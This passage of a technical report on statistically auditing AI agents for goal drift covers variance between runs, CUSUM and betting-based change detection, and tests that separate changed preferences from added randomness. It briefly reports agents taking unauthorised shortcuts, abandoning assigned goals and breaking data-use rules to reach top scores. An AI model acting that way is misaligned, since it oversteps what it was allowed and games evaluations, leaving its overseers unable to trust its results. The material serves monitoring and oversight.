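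For most models, the results after the takeover varied a great deal from run to run. The researchers conclude that resistance to this kind of drift is brittle and sensitive to small changes in the context. All the runs continued the same GPT-4o mini record, so we cannot tell from them how much a different record would have changed the results. To generalise, an auditor would have to vary the inherited record as well as the seed.

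An average can hide how an agent's scores vary between runs. In another test, the researchers changed the system goal partway through and found that agents almost always followed either the old goal or the new one perfectly. If half of an agent's runs scored 0 and half scored 1, the average would be 0.5, the same as for an agent that split its money evenly every time. The two behaviours need different explanations, so an auditor should look at each run's score as well as the average.

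An unclear prompt can also raise an agent's drift score. With the original strong prompt, agents often wrote messages that agreed with the system goal but still scored above zero for drift. Menon and colleagues suspected that the agents did not realise they had to sell the stocks they already held. When they added this requirement to the prompt, GPT-5-mini's adherence went from imperfect to consistently perfect, but most other models improved slightly or not at all. At least for GPT-5-mini, part of the apparent drift was probably a misunderstanding of the task.

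The researchers also built a simulated emergency room, where the system goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The score was the number of patient pairs in the wrong order, divided by the largest number possible for that queue. The agents' scores were generally low but more volatile than in the simulated stock market. Some of this volatility may come from the way the score is calculated. With one insured and one uninsured patient, there is only one pair, so the score is either 0 or 1. With three of each, there are nine pairs, so one pair in the wrong order gives a score of 0.11. An auditor should therefore compare queues of similar size.

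### How much identical runs differ

Two studies published in 2026 measured how much an agent's performance varies when nothing has changed. Neither measured drift, but their results show how many runs an auditor may need.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software problems. They tested three models, each in two programs for running agents and at two temperatures, and repeated every combination ten times. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Reports of new agents often rest on a single run, so an apparent gain of two or three points could easily be luck.

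Scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the normal setting. In theory, a model at temperature zero always picks its most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so every run should be the same. In practice, rounding errors and the way servers group requests cause small differences. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the agent's behaviour. One model solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. An auditor who used temperature zero to try to reduce variation could therefore be auditing an agent that behaves quite differently from the one in use.

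Bjarnason and colleagues traced the variation to small differences near the start of a run. In one example, two runs of the same model at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. In one run, the agent then planned to search for a piece of code, but it looked in only one file and failed. In the other, it planned to check the source files, searched a whole directory and succeeded. To an observer, the runs would look like the work of two agents with different habits.

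An auditor must treat the run, not the step, as the unit of evidence. If any two steps in the same run had a correlation of 0.5, a run of 30 steps would give about as much information on the agent's average behaviour as two independent steps. The same problem arises with Thompson sampling, where an agent acts on one guess for a whole episode, so a long series of unusual choices may come from a single random event.

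Smaller changes take many more runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs about 9 runs of each agent to detect a change of 2 points and about 36 to detect a change of 1 point. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For the most variable agent in the study, detecting a 1-point change would take 51 runs.

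An average over 500 problems smooths out a lot of variation. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied the variation when an agent works on only one task. They had three agents, each running on two models, try to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each combination 52 times. They scored each finished program by the probability that it would rank a late flight above one that left on time.

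The averages for the six combinations differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of the same combination. When the researchers compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

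Their study also shows why an auditor should inspect unusual runs one by one. In ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the rules on how it could use the data, and these ten included the seven highest scores. Excluding them barely changed the differences between the averages, so an auditor who compares only averages could miss an agent that seriously departs from its task in 3% of runs.

### Stable rates with unclear causes

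Drift rates can also be very steady across repeated runs. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* gave 13 models tasks that each offered a tempting but unauthorised shortcut, and ran the whole set four times. Each model's drift rate had a standard deviation below 2 percentage points, although the rates ranged from 3% to 61% across models. The three models with the highest rates drifted in about 83% to 86% of runs on the tasks where they drifted at least once. If drift were a rare accident, independent from run to run, it would appear in only one of the four runs on most of those tasks. Random variation is therefore a poor explanation for this behaviour. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, however, because the researchers used trial runs to find and revise tasks that tempted agents too rarely.

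A steady rate does not explain why an agent drifts. The study's three language model judges agreed on the reason only slightly more often than chance would produce, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.085 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the labels are the same. The judges also had to say whether the first violation advanced the assigned task. They agreed 92.4% of the time, but kappa was only 0.045. These figures imply that judges who assigned the same mix of labels at random would have agreed about 92.0% of the time. The high raw agreement is therefore weak evidence that the judges could recognise the exceptions. Nor does the low kappa give much reason to think they were wrong about the typical case. An auditor who relies on such judges should report both figures and have people check a sample that includes plenty of the rarer label.

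### A procedure for the baseline

Before looking at the record, the auditor should state the smallest change that would matter. For the purchasing agent, this might be a fall of five percentage points in supplier A's share, because a smaller one would not justify taking the agent offline. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend planning comparisons around the smallest difference that would change a decision, and use a simple approximation for the number of runs:

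runs in each condition ≈ 16 × (standard deviation)² / (smallest change of interest)²

If the share varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, the auditor needs 64 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.05 at the 5% level, and 16 for a fall of 0.10. With 20 runs in each condition, the smallest change the auditor could detect with the same probability is about 0.09.

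The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much data the auditor needs to detect the fall from 67% to 51%. If every order were independent, the auditor would need about 150 orders from each period. If the agent chose one supplier for ten orders at a time, the auditor would need about 150 of these blocks, or 1,500 orders, from each period.

Next, the auditor should run the baseline many times. Twenty runs form 190 pairs, and the auditor can compute the chosen drift score for each pair, treating one run as the baseline and the other as the test. The average is the score to expect from this agent when nothing has changed. This method works for any drift formula and does not require the variation to follow a normal distribution. Because the pairs share runs, their scores are not independent, but they are enough to reveal a large bias in the formula.

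The baseline and test runs should differ only in what the auditor wants to study. They should use the same model version, temperature, prompt and tools, with a similar amount of text in the agent's context. To study the effect of hostile emails, the auditor could give the baseline agent neutral emails of the same length. Arike and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the phase in which the agent pursued a temporary goal with a long message that repeated a single token. Drift scores were much lower for nearly all models, so the length of the context alone did not explain the original result. The auditor should also alternate baseline and test runs, because the company that hosts a model can change its software at any time. If all baseline runs took place in May and all test runs in June, such a change could look like drift.

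When comparing the two sets, the auditor should keep the sign of every difference, so that a fall of 0.1 in one pair and a rise of 0.1 in another cancel out, as they should if the agent is only erratic. An auditor concerned only about falls can still use a one-sided test on the signed average. A large spread with an average near zero should also be reported, since it may be the first evidence that the agent has begun to explore more.

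For an agent that learns, the first interactions are a particularly bad baseline, because that is when it has most reason to explore. Measured against them, a purchasing agent that tried all three suppliers and then settled on A would seem to have changed its objective. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes using an agent's first 20 interactions as the baseline. It combines 12 measures of the agent's behaviour into an index and raises an alarm if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. This fixed threshold makes no allowance for how much a particular agent normally varies, and Rath tested the idea only on simulated workflows.

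A baseline can also go out of date. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that testing can still support some narrower claims about such agents, including measured run-to-run variation, if the methods mature. They warn that an agent that stores memories changes from week to week, even if nobody updates it. They therefore recommend remeasuring the baseline during use and setting conditions under which old evidence expires.

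Ordinary variation is difficult to measure in a purchasing agent that has already worked for months, because nobody can rerun those months. If the operator saved the agent's memory at an earlier date, the auditor can start many copies from it and give them the same simulated orders as copies of the current agent. Otherwise, the auditor must divide the old record into blocks and use the variation between them as the baseline, which is only safe if the agent had settled by then and its circumstances were stable. An auditor who compares each new block as it arrives also needs a sequential test, because repeated checks against an ordinary threshold will eventually produce a false alarm.

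## Testing whether behaviour has changed and whether the change lasts

An auditor monitoring a working agent keeps receiving new data, and testing it repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the auditor tests each new block of the purchasing agent's orders against the baseline at the 5% level. If nothing has changed and the blocks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after one block and 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% after 20. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) calls this a fundamental trap for people who monitor deployed models.

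Companies often use one language model as a judge to score another's outputs. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) used items that people had already scored to monitor whether such a judge had changed. On streams in which nothing changed, a z-test (a standard comparison of an average with a baseline) repeated at every observation gave a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on another. A test designed for continuous checking did so only about 3% of the time. When Li changed the judge partway through, 16 of the z-test's 60 alarms on the first dataset came before the change.

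### How CUSUM accumulates evidence

The classic remedy is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Page published in 1954. The auditor keeps a running total of the evidence for a change:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ)])

Here xₜ is the latest observation, p₀ gives its probability under baseline behaviour, and p₁ gives its probability after the change the auditor wants to detect. The auditor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a long period of ordinary behaviour before the change does not delay the alarm.

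For the purchasing agent, let supplier A's share be 67% under p₀ and 51% under p₁. An order from A lowers the total by 0.27, and any other order raises it by 0.40. At the old share, the total falls by an average of about 0.05 per order and keeps returning to zero, while at the new share it rises by about the same amount. The figures for the purchasing agent here and below are original calculations.

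CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs for ever, so auditors set its threshold by the average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm. A threshold of ln 1,000, or 6.9, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 orders before a false alarm. After the share falls to 51%, the total takes about 127 orders to reach that threshold. No method could detect the change much faster. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the shortest possible delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of the average run length divided by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer would add only about 42 orders to the delay.

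These figures assume that orders are independent. An agent might instead commit to one supplier for ten orders at a time, as a Thompson sampler might, and still send 67% of its orders to A. Two blocks in a row without A are enough to cross the threshold, and they occur after about 120 orders on average. False alarms would therefore come at least eight times as often as planned.

Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found that a simulated running robot's rewards stayed correlated for hundreds of steps even though its policy was fixed. They therefore treat whole episodes as the independent units, estimate the correlations within an episode from past episodes, and set the test's threshold by resampling those episodes. Their test detected worsening rewards faster and more often than three alternatives, and about 300 reference episodes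 were enough for reasonable results with the robot. An auditor could apply the test to any score from an agent that works in separate runs, provided the agent has stopped learning.

Deployed language models raise the same difficulty, because each prompt may depend on earlier responses. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) suggests testing whether the distribution of each score, given everything before it, has changed.

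### Betting that behaviour has changed

An always-valid test lets the auditor check the results after every observation and stop at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm above the chosen level. It works like betting that behaviour has changed, starting with a wealth of 1, at odds that would be fair if it had not.

For the purchasing agent, the gambler's wealth could be multiplied by 0.51/0.67 = 0.76 at each order from A and by 0.49/0.33 = 1.48 at any other order. If A's share is still 67%, the average factor is 0.67 × 0.76 + 0.33 × 1.48 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. To keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, the auditor rejects "no change" when the wealth reaches 20.

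The steps of CUSUM are the logarithms of these factors, but CUSUM resets the gambler's wealth to 1 whenever it falls below that. Without these resets, 1,000 ordinary orders would leave the gambler with almost nothing, and after A's share fell to 51%, the wealth would take about another 1,000 orders to reach 20. However, the plain betting test, which has no resets, has at least a 95% chance of never raising a false alarm, while CUSUM only limits how often false alarms occur. CUSUM therefore suits an auditor who monitors one agent for months, and the plain betting test suits one who compares two versions of an agent.

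*E-detectors* (2022) combines the two ideas in a family of tests that guarantee an average run length without assuming independent data. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the classic CUSUM belongs to this family. The bets must still be fair given the past. If an agent repeats each choice ten times, a bet that treats every order as an independent 67% chance is unfair, and the guarantee fails. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, extend the approach to cases where the auditor knows neither the old distribution nor the new one. One of their examples is a change in the probabilities of the next state given the current one, which would suit an agent that tends to repeat itself.

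### The behavioural shift test

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to compare a current model with a baseline version. The auditor needs only the models' outputs and proceeds as follows:

1. Give the same prompt to both versions.
2. Score each output from 0 to 1 for the behaviour of interest, such as toxicity. Call the baseline's score b and the current model's score b′.
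3. Feed both scores to a small neural network φ, which has learned from earlier prompts to tell the two versions apart.
4. Multiply the wealth by [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε).
5. Report a change if the wealth has reached 1/α. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far and take the next prompt.

The tolerance ε is the amount of change the auditor will accept. The distance between the two versions is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce. If this distance is at most ε, the average factor in step 4 is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1. The gambler therefore cannot profit on average, so the probability of ever reporting a change is at most α.

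In their first case study, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to zero and looked for changes in toxicity. They fine-tuned three models to undo their safety training and saved ten versions of each. With 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change in even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared each model with itself, using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% for up to 4,000 prompts.

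They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five sets of unrelated tasks, which made it more toxic on average. At low tolerances, the test flagged all five versions in all 24 repeats of 4,000 prompts each. In two cases where the estimated distance was within the tolerance, it reported a change in 3 of the 24 repeats, which is more than 5%. This could easily be chance, since a true rate of 5% would produce three or more false alarms in 24 repeats about 12% of the time.

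In the second case study, on translation, the researchers set the tolerance at the distance between Llama 3 with a simple prompt and Llama 3 with worked examples in its prompt. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that translated much better, exceeded this tolerance after only 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 repeats.

The test can miss a change much larger than the tolerance. Suppose an auditor scores an order as 1 if it goes to A and 0 otherwise, and sets the tolerance at 0.05 to allow a fall of five percentage points in A's share. If the share falls from 67% to 51%, the distance is about 0.16, roughly three times the tolerance. Even the best possible bet would raise the logarithm of the wealth by only 0.026 per pair of orders, while the tolerance would lower it by 0.05, so the wealth would tend to shrink and the auditor would rarely detect the fall. With the best bet, detecting it would take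 about 114 pairs at zero tolerance and about 184 at a tolerance of 0.01.

Richter and colleagues guarantee eventual detection only if the bets grow fast enough, and in this example they do not. Their experiments largely avoid the problem because they estimate distances from the betting scores themselves. An auditor should do the same, or simulate the smallest change that matters and check that the test detects it. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden backdoor, and that nobody yet has a good way to score some behaviours, such as deception.

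### What a rejection means

A rejection shows that the distribution of scores has changed, but not why. To find a tolerance for harmless variation, Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with itself under different sampling settings, including a rise in temperature from 0.7 to 1.2. They estimated the distance at 0.0038. If that estimate is right, a zero-tolerance test with enough prompts would detect a change even though the model is the same.

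A planned reduction in exploration would also trigger the test. If the purchasing agent finishes a learning phase and its operator raises its choice precision from 1 to 3, A's share rises from 67% to 95%. With the best bets, the test would detect this harmless change after about 23 pairs of orders, five times as fast as it would detect the fall to 51%. An auditor who knows about the plan should compare the agent with a baseline copy at the new precision.

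Scores may also change because the judge has changed. To check, Li had the current judge regularly re-score 200 items with fixed human scores. The monitored system cannot affect these items, so a change in their scores must come from the judge. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 120 on the other. In half of these runs, the system had changed too. The method still attributes the change to the judge in such cases because the judge's scores are no longer reliable, so the auditor has to test the system again with a stable judge. The re-scoring must also be frequent enough. With 50 items re-scored a quarter as often, the method wrongly attributed most of the simulated judge changes to the system.

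Some tests are designed to be unaffected by changes in exploration. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) applies a CUSUM-type test to the value each action would have if the agent acted as well as possible from then on. This value stays the same even if the policy that produced the data varies over time. The test requires a record of rewards and can detect both sudden and gradual changes. An auditor with delivery records and an agreed measure of quality could use it to find out whether supplier A had really become worse, but not whether the agent's own objective had changed.

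### Calibrating the threshold

A sound test can still fail if the auditor sets its threshold under the wrong conditions. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated a monitor that turns each written record of an agent's reasoning into a list of 128 numbers, then compares the average of 500 approved records with the average of the latest 100. One way to set the threshold is to split the 500 approved records in half and measure how much the halves differ by chance. With a target of 5% false alarms, this threshold flagged about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest risk tier.

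The cause is the difference in sample sizes. The variance of a comparison between samples of 500 and 100 is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, but when the auditor compares two halves of 250, it is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. If the monitor tracked a single number, this mismatch would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 11%. With 128 numbers, the chance differences add up to a nearly constant total, so almost every comparison exceeds a threshold that is slightly too low. A rough calculation made for this report, which treats the numbers as independent, gives a false alarm rate of 94%, close to the simulated rate.

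Narayanan and Nagaraj fixed the problem by repeatedly drawing random samples of 500 and 100 records from the approved set and basing the threshold on the differences between the samples' averages. The monitor then passed all ten unchanged agents and flagged all seven altered ones. But the alterations were 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, so the simulation is poor evidence about subtle drift. The method also assumes that records are independent. Its 5% target applies to each comparison separately, so an auditor who repeats the comparison every week will still accumulate false alarms.

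### Separating noise from lasting movement

After detecting a change, an auditor has to work out whether it will last. Suppose the auditor summarises each week's orders by one number, y, such as the log-odds that an order goes to A. A simple model treats y as an underlying level, x, plus noise:

yₜ = xₜ + eₜ

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + wₜ

The noise eₜ affects only one week, and its variance s measures stochasticity. The movement wₜ changes the level permanently, which makes x a random walk, and its variance v measures volatility. Both have mean zero and are independent from week to week and of each other.

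The auditor can estimate both from the differences between successive weeks:

dₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = wₜ + eₜ − eₜ₋₁

The three terms are independent, so the variance of dₜ is 2s + v. The next difference, wₜ₊₁ + eₜ₊₁ − eₜ, shares only eₜ with dₜ, with the opposite sign, so the covariance of the two differences is −s. An unusually high week caused by noise produces a rise and then a fall, while a lasting movement produces only the rise.

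If the differences have a variance of 0.05 and a covariance of −0.02, then s = 0.02 and v = 0.05 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.01. In any one week, the noise has twice the variance of the movement, but the movement accumulates, so its variance after 50 weeks is 0.5. A fall of one standard deviation would then take A's share from 67% to about 50%.

The noise need not come from exploration, because chance alone would give s = 0.02 if each week contained about 226 independent orders. With 50 weekly differences, the standard error of the estimate of v is about 0.010, as large as v itself, so the auditor would need more than 200 differences for v to be two standard errors above zero.

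### Confusing one source with the other

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, study the same problem for a learner who sees only rewards. Stochasticity (noise) and volatility both make rewards more variable, but volatility raises the correlation between successive rewards and stochasticity lowers it. The learner has to separate them because it should rely more on the latest reward when volatility is high and less when stochasticity is high. When Piray and Daw removed the part of their model that tracked one source, the model attributed that source's variance to the other, and its learning rate changed in the wrong direction.

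People can mistake noise for real change, and real change for noise. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026), 2,532 people moved a bucket to catch coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movements created volatility, and the wind created stochasticity. On average, participants relied more on the latest observation when the bird moved more, and relied on it less when the wind was stronger. However, 349 people responded to stronger wind as if the bird had moved more, and 315 responded to more bird movement as if the wind were stronger. The criteria for these groups were strict, and more than half of the participants fitted none of the study's three profiles, so the counts are a poor guide to how common each error is. A second experiment, with 723 people and outcomes that were either good or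 bad, showed the same average pattern.

An auditor's model can fail in the same way. In the worked example, an auditor who assumed that the level never moves would estimate s as 0.025 and v as zero, and dismiss real drift as noise. An auditor who assumed that every weekly change was permanent would estimate v as 0.05, five times its true value, and mistake noise for drift.

Even a model with both sources can mislead an auditor if exploration comes in spells. Suppose the purchasing agent's underlying level is constant, but 80% of each week's deviation carries over to the next, and the deviations have a variance of 0.05. The method would give s = 0.002 and v = 0.016, as if nearly all the variation were lasting movement. Comparing weeks that are further apart reveals the error. If v were 0.016, differences between weeks 20 apart would have a variance of about 0.32, but with exploration in spells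 that variance never exceeds 0.10.

By contrast, the method counts drift as noise if the agent pursues a different objective only in scattered single weeks and returns to the original each time. Daily totals would reveal a lapse that lasts several days, though they would also be noisier. Auditors should choose blocks shorter than the shortest lapse they need to detect.

The method also cannot distinguish slow movement from a single jump. A sudden fall from 67% to 51% would add about 0.009 to the estimate of v over 50 weekly differences, nearly the same as in the worked example. CUSUM is better at finding a jump, so an auditor should use both methods.

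An agent may explore more or less because its environment has changed. Piray (2026) proves in *Not all uncertainty is alike* that, for a given level of uncertainty about an option, the value of exploring it never falls as volatility rises and never rises as stochasticity rises. A good purchasing agent might therefore explore more when suppliers' quality starts to shift over time (volatility) and less when individual deliveries become more erratic (stochasticity). The auditor could test whether this explains a change in behaviour by varying volatility and stochasticity separately in a simulated market. *Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty* describes a suitable design from a study of people, in which the best of three options gives a reward 80%, 70% or 60% of the time and the payoffs change every 25 or every 10 choices.

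### Does drift settle at a level?

*Drift No More?* tested whether language models settle at a level of divergence by measuring how far their predictions differed from those of GPT-4.1 at each turn of a conversation. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules while later instructions pushed it to break them. For each model, the researchers fitted a line to the changes from turn to turn:

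change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

A negative b means that high divergence tends to fall, and −a/b is the level at which the average change is zero. The fitted b was negative for all three models, with and without reminders of the goal. The researchers interpret this as a force that pulls divergence back towards its usual level.

Independent noise around a fixed level would produce the same result, because a turn with high divergence would usually be followed by one with lower divergence. The slope would then be −1, and the line would explain half of the variance. Without reminders, the slopes for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B were −0.96 and −1.05, and the line explained 49% of the variance for both. These results fit a stable level, but they are weak evidence of a force that restores it. In an eight-turn conversation, even a random walk tends to give a negative slope.

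Reminders also had mixed effects in this task, lowering the fitted level for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B but raising it from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B. With reminders, the slope for Llama-3.1-8B was −2.44. A slope below −2 means each deviation is followed by a larger one in the opposite direction, so the fitted line describes a model that never settles. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent's drift has levelled off needs a much longer record, long enough to compare values many turns apart.

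## Testing whether preferences changed or choices only became more random

A CUSUM alarm after supplier A's share fell from 67% to 51% would show that the purchasing agent's behaviour had changed, but not whether its objective had changed or its choice precision had fallen. The ratio of log-odds separates the two in principle, but with a finite record, the auditor also needs to know how far the ratio could move by chance. In 1993, Swait and Louviere published a test that accounts for this chance variation when researchers compare the choices of two groups of consumers. The test also applies to agents because, as Rawat and Rust show, the Boltzmann policies of IRL and the multinomial logit models of econometrics give the same choice probabilities.

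### The Swait–Louviere test

Sawtooth Software's *Statistical Testing* explains the procedure with Polish and Belgian consumers, who might share the same preferences even though the Poles answer more consistently. For an auditor, the two groups are two periods in the work of one agent. The auditor fits four models and records the log-likelihood of each, which is the logarithm of the probability of the recorded choices under that model:

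1. A model of the first period alone (LL₁).
2. A model of the second period alone (LL₂).
3. A model of both periods with the same preferences but separate precisions (LL_S).
4. A model of both periods with the same preferences and the same precision (LL_P).

To fit the third model, the auditor multiplies all the preferences in the second period by one positive number and adjusts it until the fit stops improving. If preferences really stayed the same, separate preferences for each period should improve the fit only by chance. The likelihood ratio statistic measures the improvement:

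preference statistic = −2 × [LL_S − (LL₁ + LL₂)]

The auditor compares it with a chi-squared distribution. If it is significant, preferences changed and the test stops there. Otherwise, the auditor calculates a second statistic, with one degree of freedom, to find out whether precision changed:

precision statistic = −2 × (LL_P − LL_S)

The procedure cannot show that both preferences and precision changed, because once preferences differ, the two periods have no common scale for comparing precision.

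The preference statistic has K − 1 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of preference values in each model, although Sawtooth Software gives K + 1. The two separate models have 2K free values between them, and the third model has K preferences and one relative precision, so the difference is 2K − (K + 1) = K − 1. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016) also use K − 1 in *Discrete choice models*, for a comparison with four attributes. The mistake matters most when K is small. With three suppliers, only the values of A and B relative to C affect choices, so K is 2 and the correct number is 1. An auditor who used 3 would set the threshold at 7.81 instead of 3.84, which would cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.5% and make real drift much easier to miss.

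### The purchasing agent's orders

Suppose the auditor has 200 orders from each period. In the first, the agent placed 133 with A, 49 with B and 18 with C. If its objective then changed as in the earlier example, a typical second period would contain 101, 81 and 18. The preference statistic is about 9.2, well above the 3.84 threshold, so the auditor concludes that preferences changed. If the agent's precision halved instead, the typical counts would be 101, 62 and 37. The preference statistic is then below 0.01 and the precision statistic is about 12.6, which correctly indicates that preferences stayed the same and choices became more random. All figures for the purchasing agent in this section are original calculations.

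With only three options, the auditor can get nearly the same answer by hand. Let x₁ and y₁ be the log-odds of A and B against C in the first period, and x₂ and y₂ those in the second. If only precision changed, the two pairs are proportional, so

D = x₁y₂ − y₁x₂

should be close to zero. The delta method, a standard approximation, gives the standard error of D from the sampling errors of the log-odds. The variance of ln(n_A/n_C) is about 1/n_A + 1/n_C, where n_A and n_C are the numbers of orders, and the covariance of the two log-odds in a period is about 1/n_C. For the changed objective, D is 1.28 and its standard error is 0.44, so z is about 2.9. A z beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

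The table gives this z for three possible causes of the fall to 51%. The last column applies the same method to the differences in share, A − C and B − C. Random picks from all three suppliers shrink both differences by the same proportion.

| Cause | Later orders from A, B and C | z from log-odds | z from share differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed objective | 101, 81, 18 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Halved precision | 101, 62, 37 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
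| Random on 48% of orders | 101, 57, 42 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

With 200 orders, only the agent with the changed objective gives a significant result, but a larger sample would make false positives more likely for the other two. With 2,000 orders per period and the same shares, the agent that picks at random on 48% of orders would have a log-odds z of about −2.3. The auditor would then wrongly report a change of preferences, because the log-odds test assumes Boltzmann noise. Testing share differences instead would produce a similar false positive for the agent with halved precision, with a z of 2.3.

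Using both measures helps distinguish a changed objective from increased randomness. Lower precision raises the z from share differences, and random picks lower the z from log-odds, so the two measures move in opposite directions if both kinds of randomness increase together. The changed objective in this example raises both. Movement in the same direction doesn't prove that the objective changed, however, because an agent that picked at random more often while choosing more precisely on its other orders would lower both measures.

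Both formulas may be wrong for a language model agent, because its sampling temperature applies to tokens and the suppliers' shares may not respond as either formula predicts. An auditor could run copies of the original agent at several temperatures and use whichever measure stays near zero.

### When the test gives the wrong answer

A finding of "same preferences, lower precision" can hide a real difference. Davis and colleagues simulated two samples of 5,000 people, each of whom made one choice among options with four attributes. People in the first sample cared about all four attributes. Those in the second cared about only two and chose more erratically. The test did not reject the hypothesis that both samples had the same preferences, with a statistic of 0.02 against a threshold of 7.81. The second sample's estimates were all roughly a third of the first's. This happened to include the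 estimates for the two attributes that people in the second sample did not care about, which were small but not zero.

They also used a real survey about compensating for damage to marine wildlife, and separated out the 68 of its 318 respondents who seemed to have answered at random. The test still did not reject the hypothesis that these 68 had the same preferences as the other 250, because the fitted model shrank the preferences of the 68 almost to zero, with a relative precision of about 0.00000002.

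An auditor could make the same mistake with an agent that has lost its objective. If the purchasing agent's later orders were 67, 67 and 66, the z from log-odds would be 0.05. The agent would appear to still prefer A, although its later orders contain no evidence of that. Davis and colleagues recommend that researchers report rescaled preferences for every group. For an auditor, this means checking whether the second period alone still shows a significant preference for A. If it does not, the auditor should conclude that the record is uninformative about the agent's present objective.

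The test can also reject equal preferences when no obvious cause exists. Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, asked 172 people in central Germany the same five questions about wind farms, 11 months apart. Each question offered three programmes that differed in matters such as turbine height, distance from homes and monthly cost. People repeated their earlier choice 59% of the time. The log-likelihoods were −711.67 for the first survey, −694.76 for the second and −1,444.13 for the model with common preferences and separate precisions. The preference statistic is therefore

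−2 × [−1,444.13 − (−711.67 − 694.76)] = 75.40

which was significant at the 1% level. Yet the amount people would pay differed significantly for only one attribute. Changes in people's finances and attention to wind power since the first survey showed no notable correlation with how many choices they repeated.

Liebe and colleagues also report that precision was 1.08 times as high in the second survey. They call the difference significant, but their log-likelihoods do not support this. The model with equal precisions had a log-likelihood of −1,444.31, so the precision statistic is 0.36.

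According to *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*, studies that survey people on two dates generally find significant differences in the structure of their preferences. A significant statistic may therefore reflect ordinary instability, or a model that fits people imperfectly. Before comparing an agent's recent orders with its baseline, an auditor should run the test on two periods within the baseline. If the test rejects equal preferences between those periods, its threshold is too low for this agent.

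### Can randomness and preferences be separated at all?

Econometricians disagree about how much this kind of analysis can show. People may differ both in their tastes and in how randomly they choose. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010) proposed a model in which tastes and precision both vary randomly from person to person, and compared it with simpler models on ten data sets. Other researchers treated such models as a way to measure the two sources of variation separately.

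Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that differences in precision cannot be separated from differences in taste, because choices depend only on the product of precision and taste. If precision varies from person to person, all of a person's coefficients rise or fall together, which the analyst sees as correlation between them. Tastes can also be correlated for other reasons, as Hess and Train (2017) illustrate with appliance purchases in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*. People who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap financing, while those who dislike debt may want rebates and avoid financing. Differences in precision would add further correlation. If the overall correlation is 0.3, the analyst cannot tell from the choices how much each cause contributes.

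Hess and Rose illustrate the argument with 17,020 choices in which 2,197 people in Denmark traded travel time against cost. Adding random precision to a model with normally distributed, correlated tastes improved the log-likelihood by about 307. This improvement may not reflect differences in precision between people, because multiplying the two distributions also creates a more flexible one. When Hess and Rose used lognormal distributions for both precision and tastes, the product was lognormal too, so the models with and without random precision were mathematically equivalent. Adding random precision then improved the log-likelihood by only about 3, a difference due to simulation error.

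The disagreement has continued over newer models that sort people into hidden classes. Davis and colleagues write that models with separate classes for preferences and precision effectively separate the two. A year later, Hess and Train include these models among those that do not separate them. Hess and Train's identification argument seems stronger, since we cannot tell from a better fit which of two equivalent explanations is true.

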